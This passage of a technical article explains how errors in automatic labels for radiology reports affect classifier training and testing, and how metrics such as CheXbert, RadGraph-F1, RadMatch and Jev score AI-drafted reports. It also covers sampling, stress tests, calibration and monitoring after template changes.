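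If the labeller's and classifier's mistakes aren't independent, the classifier's measured performance can also be too high. Chavoshi and colleagues give an example in which 30% of patients have the disease, the labeller has 90% sensitivity and specificity, and the classifier has 80% for both. If their mistakes overlap as little as possible, the classifier's measured sensitivity falls to 62%. The paper gives an upper limit of 81.6%, but that figure divides by the classifier's 3,800 positives instead of the labeller's 3,400. The paper's formula gives a limit of 91%, well above the true 80%. Shared mistakes are a risk when a team trains and tests a classifier on labels from the same labeller, since the classifier may learn to repeat the labeller's mistakes.

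A doctor can remedy this with fairly little work when the finding is rare. In the pneumonia example, the labeller marks 574 of 10,000 reports as positive. If a doctor reads those 574 and removes the 392 false positives, a flawless classifier's measured sensitivity returns to 100%. The 18 cases the labeller missed would remain among the negatives, but they would lower measured specificity by only 0.2 points.

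### Wrong labels in training

Random errors do less damage in training than in testing. Let p be the true probability that a patient has the disease, given the image. With enough examples, a classifier trained on labels with sensitivity Se and specificity Sp learns to output

q = (1 − Sp) + (Se + Sp − 1)p.

If a labeller has 91% sensitivity and 96% specificity, a patient whose probability of disease is p gets a positive label with probability q = 0.04 + 0.87p. A classifier trained on these labels learns to predict q instead of p, so it gives a probability of 4% to someone who certainly doesn't have the disease. It still ranks patients in the right order, because q rises with p, but it needs more images to learn this than it would with correct labels.

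Labelling errors that depend on the image do more harm than random ones, and more data will not correct them. For example, radiologists probably hedge more often when a disease is faint, so a labeller that marks hedged findings as negative will mislabel faint disease most often. Kreutzer and colleagues cite mislabelling rates of up to 10% for older extraction methods, but a developer can't tell from the rate alone which kind of error the labels contain.

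### When the report and the image disagree

Even a perfect labeller can supply poor labels for images, because a report does not list everything the image shows. In *VisualCheXbert*, Jain, Smit and colleagues (2021) measured the difference between report labels and image labels on 500 chest X-ray studies from Stanford. Five radiologists labelled the images without seeing the reports or the patients' histories, and their majority vote became the reference. Another radiologist labelled only the impressions of the reports.

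The table gives the F1 of the report labels against the image labels. The lower figure is the F1 when every uncertain report label is counted as wrong, and the higher figure is the F1 when all of them are counted as right.

| Category | Positive images | F1 of report labels |
|---|---|---|
| Support devices | 261 | 0.86 |
| Lung opacity | 264 | 0.68–0.69 |
| Pleural effusion | 104 | 0.64–0.71 |
| Oedema | 78 | 0.45–0.58 |
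| Cardiomegaly | 151 | 0.42–0.46 |
| Atelectasis | 153 | 0.23–0.60 |
| No Finding | 62 | 0.38 |
| Enlarged cardiomediastinum | 253 | 0.09–0.21 |

Some of the disagreement comes from the labelling rules. The radiologist who labelled the reports had to mark only the most specific finding, and so left "lung opacity" blank when a report described oedema. The radiologists who labelled the images marked both. This difference probably explains most of the 223 images with an enlarged cardiomediastinum that were missed in the report labels. A simple rule that fills in the broader category could remove some of the disagreement.

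Other disagreements reflect how radiologists work. For 101 of the 151 images with an enlarged heart, the report label was negative. In intensive care, where patients have repeated X-rays, radiologists often don't mention an enlarged heart unless something important has changed. Some reports mentioned it only in the findings section, which the labelling radiologist didn't have.

For pleural effusion, 65 studies had a positive report label and a negative image label. Radiologists who had seen earlier scans described a "decreased" or "trace residual" effusion, which colleagues looking at a single image judged too slight to count. In these cases the report may well describe the patient's condition better, because the image label reflects only what can be seen on one X-ray.

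These results are much worse than those of Wood and colleagues for brain MRI, but that comparison covered only whether the scan was normal, and it used whole reports.

Jain and colleagues then trained a BERT model, VisualCheXbert, to predict image labels from the report, using training labels from an image classifier. Against the radiologists' image labels, its average F1 was 0.14 higher than that of an approach based on the CheXpert rules (95% interval 0.12 to 0.17), and between 0.12 and 0.21 higher than that of the radiologist who labelled the reports.

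VisualCheXbert can mark a heart as enlarged when the report doesn't mention the heart, because some findings make others more likely. That may help a team that needs labels for images, but it makes the model unsuitable for alerts or for counting what radiologists reported, because a doctor who looked for the finding in the text would not find it.

### Labellers as judges of AI-written reports

Developers of programs that draft radiology reports also use labellers to score the drafts. For a CheXbert score, they run CheXbert on the draft and on the radiologist's report, then compare the two sets of labels. For RadGraph-F1, they use a model to mark the entities and relations in both texts, then calculate F1 from the overlap.

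Three invented pairs show how the two scores differ. The last column counts only entities, and the example assumes both programs read the sentences correctly.

| Radiologist | Draft | CheXbert labels | RadGraph entity F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Small left pleural effusion" | "Small right pleural effusion" | Same | 0.75 |
| "Enlarged heart" | "Cardiomegaly" | Same | 0 |
| "Small pneumothorax" | "No pneumothorax" | Different | 0 |

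CheXbert's labels don't include the side, so the first draft gets a perfect score despite an error that could lead a doctor to put a drain in the wrong side of the chest. RadGraph-F1 detects the error but still scores the draft higher than the harmless rewording in the second row.

Labelling errors add to these problems. If CheXbert misreads the same phrase in both the draft and the report it is compared with, the mistakes cancel out, but if only the draft contains the phrase, a correct draft loses marks or a wrong one gains them. A program that imitates the wording of its training reports could therefore score better than one that makes the same statements in different words.

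### How well the scores match radiologists' error counts

Researchers check such scores by asking radiologists to count the errors in a set of drafts. They then calculate Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings pair by pair. Without ties,

τ = (pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked the opposite way) / all pairs.

A tau of 1 means the score ranks the drafts exactly as the radiologists do, 0 means no relation, and 0.5 means it orders three out of four pairs correctly. The studies below use a version that corrects for ties.

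Two papers from September 2026 make this comparison. *RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) introduces a scoring system built on a generative model and tests it on four sets of drafts. The first column below uses radiologists' counts of all errors, and the others use only counts of clinically significant errors. GREEN is an earlier score, also based on a generative model.

| Score | ReXVal | RadPref | RadEvalExpert | Body CT |
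|---|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist against another | 0.81 | 0.77 | – | 0.40 |
| RadMatch | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| GREEN | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| RadGraph-F1 | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

RadGraph-F1 does fairly well on ReXVal, where the drafts are existing reports retrieved from an archive. It does no better than chance on RadEvalExpert, where three report-writing programs produced the drafts. RadEvalExpert is closer to what developers use RadGraph-F1 for.

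The other paper, *Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports?* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), includes CheXbert scores. Jev is a commercial model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no text. This table shows tau for all errors.

| Score | RadEvalX, 100 drafts | RadEvalExpert, 624 drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Jev, one question per statement | 0.573 | 0.398 |
| GREEN | 0.448 | 0.180 |
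| Number of findings in the two reports | 0.288 | 0.261 |
| RadGraph-F1 | 0.227 | 0.014 |
| CheXbert accuracy, five findings | 0.177 | 0.172 |
| CheXbert accuracy, all findings | −0.031 | −0.167 |

Counting findings without checking any of them matched the radiologists' totals better than CheXbert or RadGraph-F1 did. The CheXbert score that uses all findings has a negative tau, so drafts with more errors tended to get slightly better scores.

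Part of this comes from how the scores are calculated. Longer reports have more chances for error, so a score that adds up errors varies with report length, while F1 and accuracy are proportions and don't. When Huang and colleagues converted the results of a fuller, seven-question version of Jev into an F1, its tau on 200 RadEvalExpert drafts fell from 0.320 to 0.111. CheXbert and RadGraph-F1 may therefore be better at detecting wrong statements than the table suggests. The table also covers single drafts, whereas developers usually compare programs by their average scores over a whole test set. But the results are a good reason not to use either score to decide whether an individual draft is safe.

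### What the newer judges do

RadMatch compares two reports in three steps. A generative model first splits each report into single findings. It then matches findings about the same thing, even if one report lists it as present and the other as absent. Finally, fixed rules and the model grade the differences in each match, such as side, size or certainty, and determine whether each error is clinically significant. Users can trace each counted error to a pair of findings or to an unmatched finding.

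Three radiologists reviewed 1,091 of these decisions from 60 studies. They confirmed 98.5% of the matches and 93.6% of the counted errors, but agreed with only 75 of the 100 errors RadMatch called significant. They saw RadMatch's answer before giving their own, which probably raised all three figures. RadMatch doesn't rank drafts better overall than a single request for the number of significant errors (its tau on ReXVal was 0.79, against 0.81 for the single request), but it has the advantage that a radiologist can check the result.

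Corbière and colleagues compared current report-writing programs with a fixed template that describes every scan as normal. In 38 of 41 tests on CT reports, the program made significantly more clinically important errors than the template did.

Jev works on single statements too. For each one, it gives the probability that the other report supports it (p_s), contradicts it (p_c) or doesn't address it (p_u). The score is

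E = Σ (p_c + p_u) over the draft's statements + Σ p_u over the radiologist's statements.

The first sum counts wrong and unsupported statements and the second counts omissions. Jev's judgements cost less than three US cents per 100 pairs of reports, excluding the cost of splitting the reports into statements. Jev scored about the same as RadMatch on all errors in RadEvalX (0.573 against 0.580) but lower on the clinically significant ones (0.346 against 0.491). A developer who cares mainly about clinically significant errors has a reason to pay for RadMatch, the slower method.

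### Sampling by status

A hospital can find its own labeller's errors by checking a sample of local reports, but not by relying on a published accuracy figure. A purely random sample wastes most of the effort because it contains few examples of rare labels. In the Stanford collection, only 0.3% of reports describe a fracture as uncertain, so a random 1,000 would contain about three. In the validation of *BRAX, Brazilian labeled chest x-ray dataset*, two radiologists checked rule-based labels on 1,000 randomly chosen reports. The published table has no score for pneumonia labelled as absent or consolidation labelled as uncertain, presumably because the sample contained no such cases.

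It is better to collect a set number of reports for each status. Suppose a radiologist identifies 50 reports that hedge about pneumonia, and the labeller marks 45 of them as uncertain. That is 90%, but 50 reports leave a lot of room for chance. The Wilson interval, which works well for small samples and high percentages, is

[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the observed share, n the number of reports and z = 1.96 for a 95% interval. Here it runs from 79% to 96%. With 180 correct out of 200, it narrows to between 85% and 93%. Even a perfect 50 out of 50 is compatible with a true rate of 93%.

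To find such reports, the radiologist can search for words such as "possible" and "cannot exclude", though this will miss unusual hedges. The radiologist can also sample the labeller's output, for example 200 reports from each status. The example below uses an archive of 100,000 reports, with pneumonia labels in the same proportions as at Stanford. The results of the check are invented.

| Labeller's answer | Reports | Truly positive in sample of 200 | Estimated true positives |
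|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 2,400 | 180 | 2,160 |
| Uncertain | 8,400 | 20 | 840 |
| Negative | 1,000 | 2 | 10 |
| Blank | 88,200 | 1 | 441 |

The labeller's precision is 90%, but it found only 2,160 of an estimated 3,451 positive reports, a recall of 63%. Recall calculated from the unweighted samples would have been 89% (180 of 203), so weighting by the size of each group is essential.

The last number in the table is the least certain. Finding one positive report in a sample of 200 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.09% to 2.8%, or about 80 to 2,450 missed reports. The hospital can narrow this range by searching the blank reports for related words, such as "infiltrate" or a misspelling of "pneumonia", and sampling separately from the reports that contain them and those that don't. Whoever labels the sample by hand shouldn't see the labeller's answers first.

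### Altered sentences

Sampling shows how often a labeller fails, and a stress test helps show why. The user writes short sentences whose correct labels are known, changing one detail at a time. A set for pneumothorax might begin like this:

| Sentence | Correct status |
|---|---|
| "Small left pneumothorax." | Positive |
| "No pneumothorax." | Negative |
| "Pneumothorax (−)." | Negative |
| "No change in the small pneumothorax." | Positive |
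| "The pneumothorax has resolved." | Negative |
| "Pneumothorax cannot be excluded." | Uncertain |
| "No pleural effusion." | Blank |

Huang and colleagues built a set of 131 items for Jev, covering nine kinds of negation, uncertainty and other details. Jev gave the expected answer for 125. After looking at the errors, the researchers decided that three of their own answers were wrong and that one item combined two claims. On the corrected set, Jev got 129 right. The corrections seem reasonable, but the second score is slightly inflated because the researchers checked the items Jev had failed.

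One of the two remaining failures involved a double negative. Jev marked "There is no evidence to suggest the absence of a left pleural effusion" as contradicting a report of a left effusion. In the other, it marked "No acute osseous abnormality" in a chest report as contradicting a claim about a broken femur, which the report doesn't cover. A labeller could make a similar mistake by turning a general statement about bones into a specific denial.

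A perfect score on a small test is weak evidence that a labeller is reliable. Jev answered all 22 items on direct negation correctly, but it missed about 8% of 1,398 sentences deliberately edited to negate a finding, at the usual cut-off of 0.5. The two tests differ in format, but a labeller with a true success rate of 92% would quite often get all 22 items right. A stress test is most useful for finding a type of sentence that the labeller always gets wrong. The user can then search the archive to see how common that type is.

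### Can the labeller flag its own mistakes?

A hospital could use an encoder's probabilities to pick out doubtful reports and send them to a person. This works best if the labeller is well calibrated, meaning that labels with a probability of 0.9 are right 90% of the time. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator sorts the labels into bins by probability and compares the average probability in each bin with the share that were correct:

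ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |share correct in bin b − average probability in bin b|.

Here n_b is the number of labels in bin b and N is the total. In this invented example with 1,000 labels, the ECE is about 0.04.

| Average probability | Labels | Correct | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 800 | 95% | 0.024 |
| 0.80 | 150 | 70% | 0.015 |
| 0.55 | 50 | 50% | 0.0025 |

The labeller made 110 errors. A person who rereads the 200 least certain labels will find 70 of these errors, compared with about 22 in a random 200 labels. The other 40 errors are among the labels with a probability of about 0.98. If the hospital trusted those probabilities, it would expect only 16 errors there.

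Temperature scaling can correct this overconfidence. It divides all the output layer's scores by the same number T before the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

p = softmax(Wc / T).

The developers choose the T that gives the lowest loss on labelled reports they didn't use for training. Suppose the scores are 4 for negative, 1 for uncertain and 0 for the other two statuses. The probability of "negative" is 0.92 with T = 1 and 0.67 with T = 2. Changing T never changes the order of the statuses, so the labeller makes the same errors as before, but the hospital gets a more accurate estimate of how many there are.

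Using one T for all findings may fit common statuses well and rare ones badly. A developer could change the released CheXbert program to output probabilities, then fit a separate T for each category.

There is little evidence on how well calibrated BERT labellers are on radiology reports. The closest result here comes from Huang and colleagues, who tested how well DeBERTa, a BERT-type model, judges whether a report supports a statement. The version they tested had been trained for this task on general text. On 19,513 sentences, about 45% of which contained a deliberate error, DeBERTa's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.10 and Jev's was 0.12.

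They then recalibrated both models on half of the studies with isotonic regression, which replaces each probability with the error rate observed at that level, without changing the order of the probabilities. On the other half, ECE fell from 0.107 to 0.006 for DeBERTa and from 0.124 to 0.008 for Jev. But both halves had the same artificial mix of errors. A hospital where errors are much rarer would have to recalibrate on its own reports, because the corrected probabilities would be wrong there.

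The same test shows the danger of relying on confidence alone. Jev gave 12,377 sentences an error probability below 10%, averaging 0.4%, yet 16.7% of them contained an error. Many of these errors were typing errors and repetitions, which a judge of medical content can reasonably ignore. Even if all 1,638 sentences with such errors were in this group, 4% of the remaining sentences would still have a factual error, ten times the predicted rate. A hospital that refers only uncertain reports to a person should therefore also have someone read a small random sample of the confident ones.

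### After templates or definitions change

A BERT labeller that passed these checks needs rechecking when the reports change, because a new template could raise or lower its accuracy. Results from generative models suggest that report layout matters. Klenske, in the Radiological Society of North America's *Daily Bulletin*, describes a study at several hospitals in which accuracy was higher when reports were better structured. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) adds that a hospital's lower score often reflected more variable reports rather than less expertise among its radiologists.

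The easiest way for a hospital to spot possible errors is to plot the share of reports that receive each status every month, which requires no new manual labels. If it has 5,000 reports a month and 9.3% are usually positive for pneumothorax, chance alone would move the figure outside the range of about 8.5% to 10.1% in only 5% of months. A jump to 13% in the month a new template arrives is a good reason to read some of the reports, though the rise might be real because the mix of patients also changes. A template that adds the line "Pneumothorax: none" to every report should raise the negative share and lower the blank share. If the positive share rises as well, the labeller is probably misclassifying the new line.

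This won't reveal errors that balance out, so the hospital also needs fresh labelled samples. Small samples detect only large changes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 95% to 90%, the hospital needs about 430 labelled reports from before the change and 430 from after it. At 50 reports a month, it would take almost nine months to label 430. It makes more sense to label a large batch when the hospital knows something has changed, such as a template, a reporting system or the labeller itself.

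If the hospital changes a definition, for example by counting "cannot be excluded" as positive, a radiologist has to relabel the affected test reports before anyone scores the labeller again. The hospital should also rerun the labeller on older reports, or at least store the labeller's version and the definitions with every label. Otherwise, a researcher who later finds a sudden rise in pneumonia labels won't know whether more patients had pneumonia or the definitions had changed.
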